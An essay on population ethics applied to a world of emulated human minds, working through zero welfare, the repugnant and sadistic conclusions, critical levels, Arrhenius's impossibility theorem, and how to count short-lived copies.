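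The exception might cover ems if engineers could remove all pain and frustration. Otherwise, a single bad hour is enough for an em's life to fail, and every human life fails for the same reason. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes Benatar's conclusion that it would be better if there were "no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)". We can't use this argument to decide whether low wages and long hours push a life below zero, because it leads to the same conclusion about Ines and the happiest human in world H. Benatar has a separate argument, based on how much harm human lives contain, and whether it applies to ems depends on how they would live.

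### Broome's two neutral levels

In the chapter *A Life Worth Living* (2004), the Oxford philosopher John Broome sets zero using a neutral level for continuing to live, the level of well-being at which living longer is exactly as good for the person as not living longer. A life spent entirely at that level has a lifetime welfare of zero. Cullity's *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book of the same name, explains that Broome then takes the welfare of any life to be the sum of how well it goes at each time.

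Cullity doubts that times can be added up in this way. Nelson Mandela was badly off in prison on Robben Island, but his life as a whole seems to have been better for him because he triumphed over that hardship. In that case, Ines's −80 could be too low if her two centuries of strain led to something she was proud of, or too high if they only left her too inflexible to compete.

Broome's second neutral level is the lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Other writers call this a critical level, and it need not be zero. If it were 10, the ems in world E, whose lifetime welfare is 5, would have lives that are good for them and worth continuing, but adding them would make the world worse. "Barely worth living" can refer to either level.

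Many people feel that there is no such single level, and that adding a person is neither good nor bad if their life falls anywhere in a wide range between wretched and superb. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) says he shares this feeling, and quotes Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

He argues that such a range leads to a contradiction. Suppose adding one em at 5 leaves a world exactly as good as before, and adding the same em at 1 does too. Then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good. But they contain the same people, and the added em is better off in the first, so the first is better.

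A defender of the range can reply that adding the em makes the world neither better nor worse, but not equally good either. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out real harms. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 10, and creating the ems of world E lowers every human from 60 to 0. The humans lose 600 billion units. The ems add 50 trillion measured from the bottom of the range and subtract 50 trillion measured from the top. The new world is therefore better than H on the first measure and worse on the second, so it does not count as worse overall, even though every human has lost everything that made life good and adding the ems was supposed to be neutral. Broome concludes that there is at most one neutral level for adding a life. He also thinks its exact position is vague, which, as Cullity points out, brings back some of the same problems.

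### Muzak and potatoes, or joys and agonies

Neither of Broome's definitions gives much idea of what a life just above zero would be like. Parfit described two such lives in 1986. In one, the ecstasies just make up for the agonies. The other is free of suffering but drab, with nothing except "muzak and potatoes".

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) called these the Roller-Coaster and Drab versions, and admitted that "muzak and potatoes" was too simple a description. People like us would not all have lives just above zero in such conditions. Some would make their lives fairly good by composing long poems or thinking about intellectual problems, as some political prisoners have done in solitary confinement. Others would find life worse than nothing. He therefore asked readers to imagine beings with much simpler minds than ours.

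Ems can't be beings of that kind, at least at first, because they are copies of people like us. A poor, busy, comfortable em doesn't fit the Roller-Coaster picture well either. Ines has no agonies, if Hanson is right about the comforts of em life. Her work is demanding and she has little leisure, though it is much better than muzak. Her life is closest to a Roller-Coaster life with very small ups and downs, with mild strain for most of the waking day and real enjoyment for a few hours.

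This makes her lifetime welfare very hard to estimate, because it is a small difference between two large sums. Over 200 years, her work comes to −2,400, her leisure to 2,000 and her retirement to 320, for a total of −80. If an hour of work scored −0.96 instead of −1, the total would be 16. Nobody can measure feelings that precisely. It is easier to tell whether a drab life is below zero, since a life with nothing bad in it can't be, however little good it contains. So to show that em lives would be below zero, a critic has to find something bad in them, such as boredom that is itself unpleasant. Showing that they would be monotonous or narrow isn't enough.

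There may not even be a precise number to find. Thornley (2022) argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that there is often no exact truth about whether some good thing is worth some bad one. For example, there may be no exact number of hours of tense drafting that a happy marriage makes up for. If so, Ines's life may be neither better nor worse than a life at zero, nor exactly as good. There would then be a band of such lives, and a life just above the band could be much better than one just below it. Rabinowicz notes in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that this makes the repugnant conclusion easier to accept.

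### Whether being alive is good in itself

All these ways of placing zero assume that a life is only as good as what it contains. Thomas Nagel disagreed, writing in 1970 that when we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive", so life can be worth living even when the bad outweighs the good. If he is right, ems just below zero could have lives worth living. Ines is 80 units short over 220 years, so being alive would only have to be worth as much as 22 minutes of mild pleasure a day to bring her above zero.

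The philosopher Andrew Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues that being alive adds nothing, by asking how the supposed bonus depends on the length of a life. The simplest answer is that it grows in proportion:

$$\lambda = a\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the life in years, $\lambda$ is the value of being alive for that long, and $a$ is a positive constant. Lee then imagines a life he calls Eternity, which lasts forever and consists of grey, neutral experience, with no pleasure, knowledge, friendship or anything else worth having. Its bonus is infinite, so it is better than any excellent life of finite length. Lee finds this incredible.

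Suppose instead that every life gets the same bonus $b$, however long it lasts. To make a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living, $b$ has to outweigh 73 years of mild badness. But then a one-minute life containing slightly less than that total badness is also worth living, even though it is about 38 million times as bad at each moment. The problem is worse if minds are easy to copy, because someone could divide any amount of suffering among enough short-lived copies and claim that every one of them had a life worth living.

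A compromise is a bonus that grows with length but levels off:

$$\lambda = \frac{c\tau}{\tau + n}.$$

Here $c$ is the most that being alive can add, and $n$ is the number of years it takes to reach half of that. Lee tries $n = 73$. A life of 73 years then gets $c/2$, so it can contain almost $c/2$ of net badness and still be worth living. A life of the same length with that much net good instead is worth just under $c$. Eternity gets the whole of $c$, so it is still better. A life of one year gets $c/74$, so it can be worth living even if it is nearly twice as bad per year as the bad life of 73 years. A larger $n$ increases Eternity's advantage, and a smaller one lets even worse short lives count as worth living.

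Lee also considers a bonus that depends on how many good things a life contains. That would avoid these results, but the bonus then seems to come from the good things rather than from being alive.

The argument is strong against the fixed bonus and the compromise. It is weaker against the proportional version, because a similar problem arises for pleasure. Roger Crisp has pointed out that if pleasure adds up, a long enough life of tiny pleasures is better than any excellent human life. Lee answers that nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is good, whereas the value of being alive is in dispute, so the claim that being alive is valuable is easier to give up. That is reasonable, but someone who already accepts the result about tiny pleasures has little reason to be shocked by Eternity.

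Lee's suggestion about the source of Nagel's intuition is more useful for judging ems. When people think a bad life is worth living, it may be worth living because it isn't actually bad, and they have overlooked some of the good things in it. If Ines enjoys noticing and understanding things while she works, that enjoyment belongs in the score for her working hours and doesn't need a separate bonus.

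### What "below zero" has to specify

Anyone who claims that em lives would fall below zero has to say what they are counting. Ines is at −80 if only pleasure and pain count, but she may be well above zero if her marriage and achievements count too. The critic would then need to say roughly how much unpleasant work such goods can make up for.

The claim also has to cover whole lives. Each of Ines's working days would score −2 in a survey, but her whole life would total 80 if she retired for 30 years instead of 20. A critic who ignores retirement, or assumes that ems won't get any, should say so.

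Thornley lists three definitions of zero welfare in use: never existing, a life spent constantly at a neutral level, and a life with nothing good or bad in it. The last is the easiest to apply to ems, because it doesn't require assigning a welfare level to someone who never exists. A critic who means that ems fall below a critical level of 10 is making a much weaker claim than one who means that they fall below zero, since the ems' lives could still be good for them.

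Finally, the critic has to say which ems the claim is about, because a veteran lawyer, a spur and a stolen copy have very different lives. One claim specific enough to be proved wrong would be that most ems who work 12-hour days have more bad than good in their lives as a whole, even counting their retirement, friendships and achievements.

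## Judging by whether lives clear the threshold

Someone who would accept the em population as long as the ems' lives are worth living could be applying any of four standards. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, positive and negative. Hanson's second criterion counts the lives with welfare above zero. Others might look at the share of lives above zero, or require that no life fall below it.

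World E, as described, is no worse than H by any of these standards. The total rises from 600 billion to 50.6 trillion, the number of lives above zero rises a thousandfold, and nobody falls below zero. The standards give different results when some or all of the ems have worse lives than this.

| | Total welfare | Lives above zero | Share above zero | Anyone below zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World H | 600 billion | 10 billion | 100% | No |
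| World E, ems at 5 | 50.6 trillion | 10.01 trillion | 100% | No |
| World E, ems at −1 | −9.4 trillion | 10 billion | 0.1% | Yes |
| World E, 99% of ems at 5 and 1% at −1,000 | −49.9 trillion | 9.91 trillion | 99% | Yes |

Changing every em's welfare by one unit changes the total by 10 trillion, more than sixteen times the combined welfare of all the humans. A small minority of ems can also decide the result. In the bottom row, nearly every em has a life worth living, but one em at −1,000 cancels out 200 ems at 5, so the ems make the world worse if more than one in 201 is at −1,000. A welfare of −1,000 is extreme compared with the humans' 60, but someone who stole a copy of an em could torture it for centuries.

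Counting the lives above zero ignores the suffering in lives below it. The bottom row would get the same score whether its 100 billion miserable ems were at −1 or −1,000,000, and creating one contented em along with a billion tortured ones would count as an improvement. The share of lives above zero ignores population size, so ten contented people score as well as ten trillion. Like the average view, it can also favor adding miserable lives to a hellish world. If 1% of existing minds have lives worth living, adding a group in which 2% do raises the share, although 98% of the new minds are miserable.

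Any real population of 10 billion humans would fail the demand that nobody fall below zero, humane as it sounds. A world with one em at −1 also fails it just as a world with a billion at −1,000 does. The demand makes more sense as a goal for whoever runs the ems than as a way to compare worlds. Of the four standards, only the total view depends on both how many lives there are and how good or bad each one is.

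### From world E to the repugnant conclusion

The humans in World E keep their excellent lives, so it is not a case of the repugnant conclusion. A world with only the ems would be one, because the total view ranks it above a world of 10 billion humans at 60. Ten trillion lives at 5 add up to 50 trillion, while the humans' lives add up to 600 billion. Parfit's 1984 mere addition argument is more troubling because it reaches the same kind of result without assuming that totals matter.

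Adding 10 trillion ems at 5 to world H, without affecting any human, gives world E. It is hard to see how E could be worse than H, since the ems' lives are good for them and nobody has lost anything. In world Z, the same 10.01 trillion humans and ems all have a welfare of 6. Z seems better than E because its total is higher (60.06 trillion against 50.6 trillion), its average is higher (6 against 5.05), and everyone is equal. But if E is no worse than H, and Z is better than E, then Z is better than H, even though every human has dropped from 60 to 6 and no life in Z is anywhere near as good as the lives in H. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* points out that this inference assumes that "better than" is transitive and that we can always compare two populations.

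The final level can be as low as we like. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, prove a general version of the argument that shows how many extra lives it needs. Suppose we start with $n$ people at welfare $h$ and want to end with everyone at a much lower level $z$. We add $r$ people at a level $d$, which is lower still but above zero, with

$$r > n\,\frac{h-z}{z-d}.$$

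The average is then below $z$, so moving everyone to $z$ raises the average. To get from 10 billion humans at 60 to a world with everyone at 0.1, we could add ems at 0.05. Just over 11.98 trillion would be enough.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) makes the first step harder to reject by having the original people gain a little. Suppose the ems' work raises every human from 60 to 61, which would fit Hanson's forecast that humans as a group get rich from owning capital. E is then better for everyone who exists in both worlds. People who think only the humans' welfare matters should prefer E, and so should people who also count the ems. Huemer argues that rejecting the second step means holding that equality can make things worse, which almost nobody believes.

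He also defends transitivity. Suppose it fails, so that A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. Compare having both A and C with having both B and D, assuming that none of the four affects the value of the others. A is better than B and C is better than D, so A and C together are better than B and D. But B is better than C and D is better than A, so B and D together are better than A and C, which contradicts the first result.

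### Accepting it

Huemer concludes that we should accept the repugnant conclusion, and he suggests several reasons why it seems so wrong. When people compare the two worlds, they may imagine living in each and ask which they would prefer, which ignores how many others get to live. They can't picture the difference between a billion and a trillion. They also underestimate how small amounts build up. Huemer gives the example of folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles. People also find it hard to judge lives of low quality, and could easily mistake a life of quality −1 for one of quality 2.

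The point about large numbers is the most convincing. It doesn't show that Z is better than H, as Huemer admits, but it does make a gut reaction to Z poor evidence, because people would react in much the same way whether or not numbers mattered. The point about low-quality lives is a problem for totalists too. If everyone mistook em lives at −1 for lives at 2, they would overestimate E's total by 30 trillion. So someone could accept the repugnant conclusion in principle and still not know whether a particular population of poor ems was a good thing.

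Many specialists no longer treat the repugnant conclusion as a disqualifying fault. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, including Broome, Tarsney and Ng, agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding it. They wrote that avoiding it "should no longer be the central goal driving population ethics research". The economist Dean Spears, one of the 29, explained in a post, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for...* (2021), that some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but think it would be no great problem if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

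One reader of the post objected that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally prominent people might be willing to sign the opposite statement. Another thought the method came close to an appeal to authority. A third replied that the statement was still informative, because Parfit had more or less founded the field on the search for a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion, and the conclusion's name suggests that nobody could accept it. That seems right. Although the statement is weak evidence that the conclusion is true, it is good evidence that you can't settle an argument just by showing that a view implies it.

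### Denying a step

In 1986 Parfit tried to block the step from E to Z by suggesting that any change which destroys one of life's best things, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse, however much people gain on balance. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to Enya, so no single step down is obviously a loss that no amount of lesser goods could make up for. Parfit's view also implies that letting a few people hear Mozart could matter more than feeding millions. He admitted that it sometimes seemed crazy even to him, but he was still defending a strong form of it in 2016.

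Even if the view is right, it may not count against ems, because Parfit had in mind a world that has lost everything excellent, whereas Hanson's ems could still listen to Mozart.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny transitivity instead. They think that enough extra time always makes up for a small drop in a pleasure's intensity, but that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as, say, fifty years of ecstasy. A series of improvements can therefore end in something worse than the starting point. Huemer replies that he doesn't share the intuition about ecstasy, and that it seems to fade when the durations are easier to grasp. For example, one second of ecstasy doesn't seem better than a thousand years of mild pleasure.

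### Raising the bar

Another way to block the argument is to say that adding the ems does make the world worse, because their lives, though good for them, aren't good enough. On a critical-level view, the value of a population is

$$(w_1 - c) + (w_2 - c) + \dots + (w_n - c),$$

where $c$ is the critical level. If $c$ is 0, this is the total view. If $c$ is 10, each human in the example contributes 50 and each em −5, so H scores 500 billion and E scores −49.5 trillion.

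Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, defend views of this kind with a positive critical level. They want a ranking that we can apply to the people a choice affects without knowing how many others exist or how well they live. Their example is a group of colonists who have lost touch with Earth and should be able to make decisions without considering how people there are doing. Such a ranking also makes the welfare of ancient Egyptians, which caused trouble for the average view, irrelevant. They show that, given a few basic conditions, only critical-level views and close variants that give extra weight to the badly off provide such a ranking. The critical level then has to be the same for every population, and positive to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

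A critical level of 10 doesn't justify deleting ems at 5 because, as Blackorby and colleagues explain, deleting an em shortens its life but can't undo its creation. If early deletion lowers an em's lifetime welfare from 5 to 2, its contribution falls from −5 to −8, and the world gets worse. On this view, there is reason not to create such an em, but once it exists, there is reason to make its life as good as possible.

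They reject the rule that extra good lives always improve the world, on the grounds that people who don't exist have no interests, so nobody gains by coming into existence. That may explain why adding an em with a welfare level of 5 needn't be an improvement, but not why it should make things worse, as a critical level of 10 implies.

This view implies the sadistic conclusion, in a stronger form than the average view does. Blackorby and colleagues note that with a critical level of 30, one life at −30 is better than four lives at 10, because the one life contributes −60 and the four together contribute −80. Arrhenius points out that, on this view, for any population of miserable people there is a worse one in which every life is worth living. If $c$ is 10, the ems of world E contribute −50 trillion, while 400 billion ems at −90 would contribute only −40 trillion. A world of tortured ems would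 then be better than a far larger world of ems with modestly good lives. Huemer finds this much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion, and it is hard to disagree.

Changing the threshold doesn't help much. The higher it is, the better a life can be and still count against the world. If it is just above zero, enough lives slightly above it still outweigh any given number of excellent ones, which is nearly the repugnant conclusion. The comparison between worlds H and E depends on whether $c$ is above or below 5, and nobody has a good way of finding out.

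Some philosophers and economists replace a single critical level with a range. On one version, a world is better than another only if it scores higher at every critical level in the range. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show that under some plausible conditions such a range can't have gaps. But a range from 0 to 10 doesn't rank H and E, and it has the problem with "greedy" neutrality that Broome identified.

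Blackorby and colleagues also construct a hybrid that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. It uses a positive critical level when average welfare is above that level, the average view when the average is between zero and that level, and the total view when the average is zero or below. A population in a higher band is always better than one in a lower band. With a critical level of 10, H is better than E, and any world with a positive average is better than any world with a negative one. However, the objection about the Egyptians applies to the hybrid, because whether to create an em can again depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect.

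### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that this pattern of fixing one problem and causing another is unavoidable. He takes five conditions that nearly everyone would want a ranking of populations to meet:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
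- Lifting enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as giving one other person a slight benefit.
- A slight loss to one well-off person can be acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- There is some number of terrible lives that is never better to add than any number of good lives.
- There are some numbers of excellent and terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good lives.

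No transitive ranking meets all five conditions. The proof starts with a huge population in which everyone is at level 1 or 2, the two lowest positive levels. By the third condition, this population is at least as good as an equally large one with some excellent lives and everyone else at 1. By the fourth, that is at least as good as a population with the same excellent lives and a group of terrible lives in place of those at 1. By the second, that is at least as good as a population in which lives at 3 replace the terrible lives and some of the excellent ones. By the fifth, together with the second, that is at least as good as a population in which a vast number of lives at 3 replace the remaining excellent lives too. Everyone is now at 3, and we can choose the numbers so that this last population is the same size as the starting one. The chain implies that the starting population is at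 least as good as the last, but by the first condition it is worse, since everyone in it is at 1 or 2.

The total view fails the fifth condition. It ranks a population of 100 billion tortured ems at −1,000 and 20.2 trillion ems at 5 above the 10 billion humans of world H. The better-off ems have 101 trillion units of welfare and the tortured ems have −100 trillion, so the total is 1 trillion, compared with 600 billion for H. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the very repugnant conclusion. It is worse than the ordinary repugnant conclusion, and Huemer's explanations for our reluctance don't explain it away as easily, since people may object to the torture and not just undervalue the lives at 5. A view with a positive critical level fails the fourth condition instead, because enough modestly good lives can be worse than any number of terrible ones.

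Arrhenius never assumes that all populations can be compared, so calling some of them incomparable doesn't avoid the theorem. Giving up transitivity would, but he has shown elsewhere that a version of the problem still applies to what people ought to do, because in some cases every available choice is wrong.

He suggests that there may be no satisfactory moral theory. A less drastic response is to give up whichever condition seems least secure. Someone who rejects the em world because the total view has one ugly implication still has to offer an alternative, and that alternative will have an ugly implication too.

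### When misery counts for more

Many people think it would be wrong to create a miserable em, but see no moral reason to create a happy one for its own sake. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Benatar relies on it too, but most people who accept it don't share his conclusion.

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. That explains why there is no need to create happy ems, since an em who never exists misses nothing. But it also seems to remove the objection to creating miserable ones. Huemer imagines a change that slightly benefits everyone alive now and creates ten billion people who live in constant agony. The new people would have no welfare if they didn't exist, so the change isn't worse for them, and on Narveson's view it is an improvement.

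One could count lives below zero against a world and give no weight to lives above zero. World E would then be exactly as good as H if all the ems were at 5, but worse if even one were at −1. Any population of 10 trillion ems would almost certainly include at least one life below zero, so under this rule adding it would make the world worse, however well most of the ems lived. The same is true of adding the next generation of humans.

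Under a milder rule, happy lives can offset miserable ones created along with them, but they can't make creating the population better than neutral. If one em in a thousand is at −1,000 and the rest are at 5, the good lives outweigh the bad one, and creating the population is neutral. If one in a hundred is at −1,000, creating it is bad. This rule is closer to how many people think about having children, but Broome's argument against a range of neutral levels is still an objection to it.

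Huemer suspects that the reluctance to count happy lives is a bias towards people who already exist. He imagines a couple, Jon and Mary, whose friend advises them not to have a third child because it would be slightly inconvenient for them. They have the child anyway, and twenty years later the friend tells the family over dinner that it would have been better if Sally, the third child, had never been born, though her life is going well. Most people would find the advice reasonable and the later remark outrageous, even though both express the same judgment. Some of the outrage must come from the rudeness of saying it in front of Sally. Still, the case works just as well for ems, since people can easily say that nobody needs another copy of a lawyer but would find it much harder to tell the copy, after a good life, that the world would be better without her.

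We could also keep the total view but give misery extra weight. If each unit below zero counts double, one em in 401 at −1,000 is enough to cancel out the rest at 5, instead of one in 201. Some people think no such weight is high enough for the worst lives.

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) gives an argument for that position but doesn't endorse it. The argument has two main premises. The first is that some number of lives of extreme torture, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough lives that are only just not worth living can outweigh any number of good lives, however good. Most people who consider these premises separately find both at least fairly plausible.

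To combine them, Mogensen assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to how its options rank. He then shows that if ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, so is a single tortured life. If it weren't, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number $k$ of slightly bad lives. Two tortured lives would then be at least as good as $2k$ slightly bad ones, and so on, until ten billion tortured lives were at least as good as ten billion times $k$ slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. Since any number of good lives can be outweighed by enough slightly bad ones, a single tortured life outweighs any number of good lives.

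On this view, one tortured em makes world E worse than H, even if the other ems have wonderful lives. The view also seems to imply that it would be better if all life ended now, since somebody will surely be tortured in the future. Mogensen mentions two possible replies. The first is that the view is only about which outcomes are better, so we could still have other reasons to keep humanity going. The second is that we could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. The second reply is weaker for ems, because a thief could copy a stolen mind and keep it in agony for longer than any human has ever lived.

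Some people think Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" supports the view. The happiness of a whole city depends on one child's misery, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with those who leave because the city is using the child. He says his own reaction changes if the child lives far away and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's suffering. A tortured stolen em would usually be like the distant child, since most other ems would gain nothing from the theft.

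Even if we give up the assumption that we can compare all populations, the argument still implies that some number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones, though one tortured life may not be enough. If that number is ten billion, one tortured em in a thousand is enough to condemn world E.

If we reject the first premise, we are back to adding up welfare. On the total view, 10 trillion ems at −1 are as bad as 10 billion at −1,000, and adding one more em at −1 makes the larger population worse. Philosophers call a result like this the reverse repugnant conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues say they can't see what is repugnant about it, and it is probably easier to accept than the claim that one terrible life outweighs everything good.

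The other option is to reject the second premise and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a version of the total view on which each life has two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and one for trivial pleasures and pains. We add up each score separately and compare the trivial totals only if the deep totals are tied. Lives just above or just below zero differ from zero only in the trivial score, so no number of them can outweigh lives with a high deep score. This avoids the repugnant conclusion and its reverse. It also undercuts many impossibility theorems, which assume that a series of small steps can connect any two levels of welfare.

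If this version is right, the important thing about a poor em is the kind of good in its life. Ines, the contract lawyer, has a long marriage and expertise, so her deep score might be positive even though her days are mildly unpleasant on balance. In that case, a trillion lives like hers would be very valuable. An em whose owner controls everything it does might have a negative deep score, and no amount of pleasant leisure could make up for that.

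## Counting copies, short-lived copies and minds that run at different speeds

We can't calculate an average without deciding what to average over, or judge whether a life is worth living without knowing which experiences belong to it. This is easy with humans, since each has one body and lives once, at roughly one speed. In World E, each em counted as one life. Counting this way becomes difficult when an em can split into a thousand copies for an afternoon, run twice in identical form, or live through a century in five weeks.

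### A thousand one-hour spurs

Most ems in Hanson's scenario are spurs, copies that exist for one short task, often about an hour of subjective time. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three because the firm doesn't have to pay for their rest and sleep, but it loses whatever they learned on the job.

The version of Ines who retires for 30 years has a life that totals 80. Counted by the hour, with 365 days to the year, that is 29,200 points, where one point is an hour of mild pleasure. She is awake for about 1.34 million hours. She might also make a thousand spurs over her career, each of which checks contracts for an hour and then ends. Each spur's hour scores −1 if it finds the work as tense as she does, and perhaps 1 if it enjoys it.

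| What counts as one | Spurs' hours at −1 | Spurs' hours at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each spur is a life | Average 28.2; 1 of 1,001 lives above zero | Average 30.2; all 1,001 lives above zero |
| Spurs are part of Ines's life | Average 28,200; her one life is above zero | Average 30,200; her one life is above zero |
| Each waking hour counts separately | Average 0.0210 per hour; no lives to count | Average 0.0225 per hour; no lives to count |

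The total is the same in every row, 28,200 or 30,200, so someone who holds the total view doesn't need to decide what a spur is, but an averagist does. If each spur counts as a life, a thousand hours of contract checking lower the average by 99.9%, even if the spurs enjoyed it and even though those hours are less than a thousandth of Ines's waking life. Hanson's criterion of counting lives worth living errs in the other direction, because a firm could raise the count from 1 to 1,001 by splitting a thousand-hour job into pleasant one-hour pieces.

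A positive critical level subtracts the same amount for every life, so totals also depend on what counts as a life. If each spur has a welfare of 1 point and the critical level is 31 points, the whole group's value is negative, even though 31 points is only about a thousandth of Ines's own welfare. Anyone who wants to use a critical level and count spurs as lives would probably have to scale the level to the length of the life.

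If an averagist averages over hours instead of lives, the figure barely moves when Ines makes her short-lived copies, but some good extra years of life then count as making things worse. Suppose the average hour in a population scores 2 and doctors give somebody ten more years at 1. The hourly average falls, even though the years are good and the patient is glad of them. Counting only hours also ignores the possibility that a hard period can be worth it for what it leads to.

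We could also draw the boundaries so that a spur's life includes everything it remembers. A spur that Ines makes after 150 years of work would then have her whole past, at −109,500 points, plus one hour. But a thousand such spurs would total about −110 million points, because the sum counts the same 150 years once for each spur. We should count shared experiences only once in the total, whatever we decide about identity.

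If a spur counts as a separate life, an hour of slightly unpleasant work is a life below zero, because the spur has no later experiences that could make up for it, as a lasting worker does. If the hour is neutral, the spur's life is at zero on a hedonistic view. It could be a little above zero if finishing a piece of work well is good in itself. In all these cases the value is close to zero. Here, "a thousand of these 1,001 lives are not worth living" describes a thousand slightly tense hours, though it sounds like a catastrophe. Claims about the share of em lives below zero mean very little without some indication of how long the lives are and how far below zero they fall.

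### Whether ending a spur is a death

In his 2017 TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares being a short-term copy to taking a drug that will stop you remembering the party you're about to attend. You could think of yourself as about to die, because tomorrow's person won't remember what you do, or you could think that you will go on and just won't remember this part. He expects ems to take the second view, because it helps them get along.

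The blog Nintil reports a longer version of the argument from 2016, which adds a case between the party and the ordinary spur. Someone archives the original em, runs the spur, and then restarts the original. Hanson thinks this case is like the party, and that ordinary spurs are like this case. Nintil objects that the party-goer goes on living after the party, whereas the spur ends and a different copy, which never had the spur's experience, carries on. A person's brain stays roughly constant over time, so it is reasonable to see yourself as distinct from your copies, and you don't share a consciousness with them.

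The objection is weak in the archive case. An em is software that may change machines overnight, so its survival can't depend on keeping the same brain. If a technician stores Ines at nine, runs a spur until ten and restarts the stored file, the result is exactly the same as if the technician had wiped that hour from her memory. It is hard to see why one would be a death and the other would not. Nintil has a much better point about spurs that run while the original is awake. There are then two minds with different thoughts, and the spur may want to continue even when the original would lose nothing if the spur ended.

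Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* includes a dialogue about being a temporary copy. You order a copy to help with a deadline, go to sleep, and wake up in a hotel room to find that you are the copy. The other you explains that after a day's work and a good dinner you will go to sleep, and tomorrow somebody will carry on with your body, your friends and all your memories except those of this day. You answer, "I still think this might be dying," and complain that you wanted to make a copy, not to be one. You can instead retire at a very slow speed, which costs extra, or stay on as something like an identical twin, in which case neither of you may ever make a temporary copy again.

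Karnofsky is sympathetic to temporary copying, and in *What counts as death?* he takes a view of identity close to Parfit's. But the dialogue shows a problem with relying on the original's consent. Ines agrees when she expects to be the one who goes home, and the spur is held to that agreement knowing it won't go home.

Hanson's prediction about what ems will believe isn't evidence that the belief is true, because he explains the belief by its usefulness. Selection would also spread it. Nintil remarks that if only Hanson held these views, the em world would be "tiled with Robin Hansons". One commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, predicted instead that copies would feel for one another rather as parents and children do, which would make ending them much harder.

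The question about death matters less for measuring welfare than it seems to, because a spur's good and bad hours count even if nobody remembers them. Hanson's talk describes an em with a thousand copies every day, only one of which goes on to the next day. This em works well over 99% of the time but remembers a life of leisure. Suppose each of the thousand works for two hours at a welfare of −1 per hour, while the one who goes on enjoys 16 hours at 2.5 per hour. The day's total is −1,960, even though the only copy left to report on it had a very good day.

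Death does matter if ending a spur is a further harm, on top of whatever its hour was like. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that applying ordinary software practice to digital minds could produce huge numbers of short lives and deaths, as owners erase older minds to make room for more productive ones. The erased minds would be "psychologically mature, chronologically young", and could live for a very long time if somebody paid for it. Shulman and Bostrom think this might give these minds an especially strong claim to resources, if dying young is a large deprivation or is unfair when others live long lives.

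Subtracting what a spur misses by ending early from its lifetime welfare would count the loss twice, because its total is already lower than it could have been. But some people think that death is bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts off. On that view, more frequent deaths make the world worse per year of life lived. If each ending is only as bad as 31 hours of tense work, Ines's thousand spurs bring the total below zero even if all of them enjoy their hour. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy every five subjective minutes, and a spur may be only paused if somebody keeps its file.

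### Whether two identical runs hold twice the welfare

Spurs start out identical and diverge once they read different contracts. Suppose instead that someone runs the same em on two machines with identical inputs, so that the two never diverge. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006) uses "Duplication" for the claim that there are then two streams of experience and "Unification" for the claim that there is only one.

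His main argument is about pain. If Unification is true, copying a brain in agony adds no agony, so there is no hedonistic reason not to copy it. Torturing somebody would also be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. Such a copy may well exist, because cosmological evidence suggests that the universe is quite likely infinite, and in an infinite universe every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. If Unification is also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because all of it would exist anyway. Under Unification, your brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state found nowhere else, and stop two minutes later.

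Bostrom found only one explicit defence of the opposing view, that two identical brains share a single experience. It comes from Arnold Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains on an operating table and swaps matching parts until all their matter has changed places. You never seem to cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which brain is which. At every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, and each can have its own experience.

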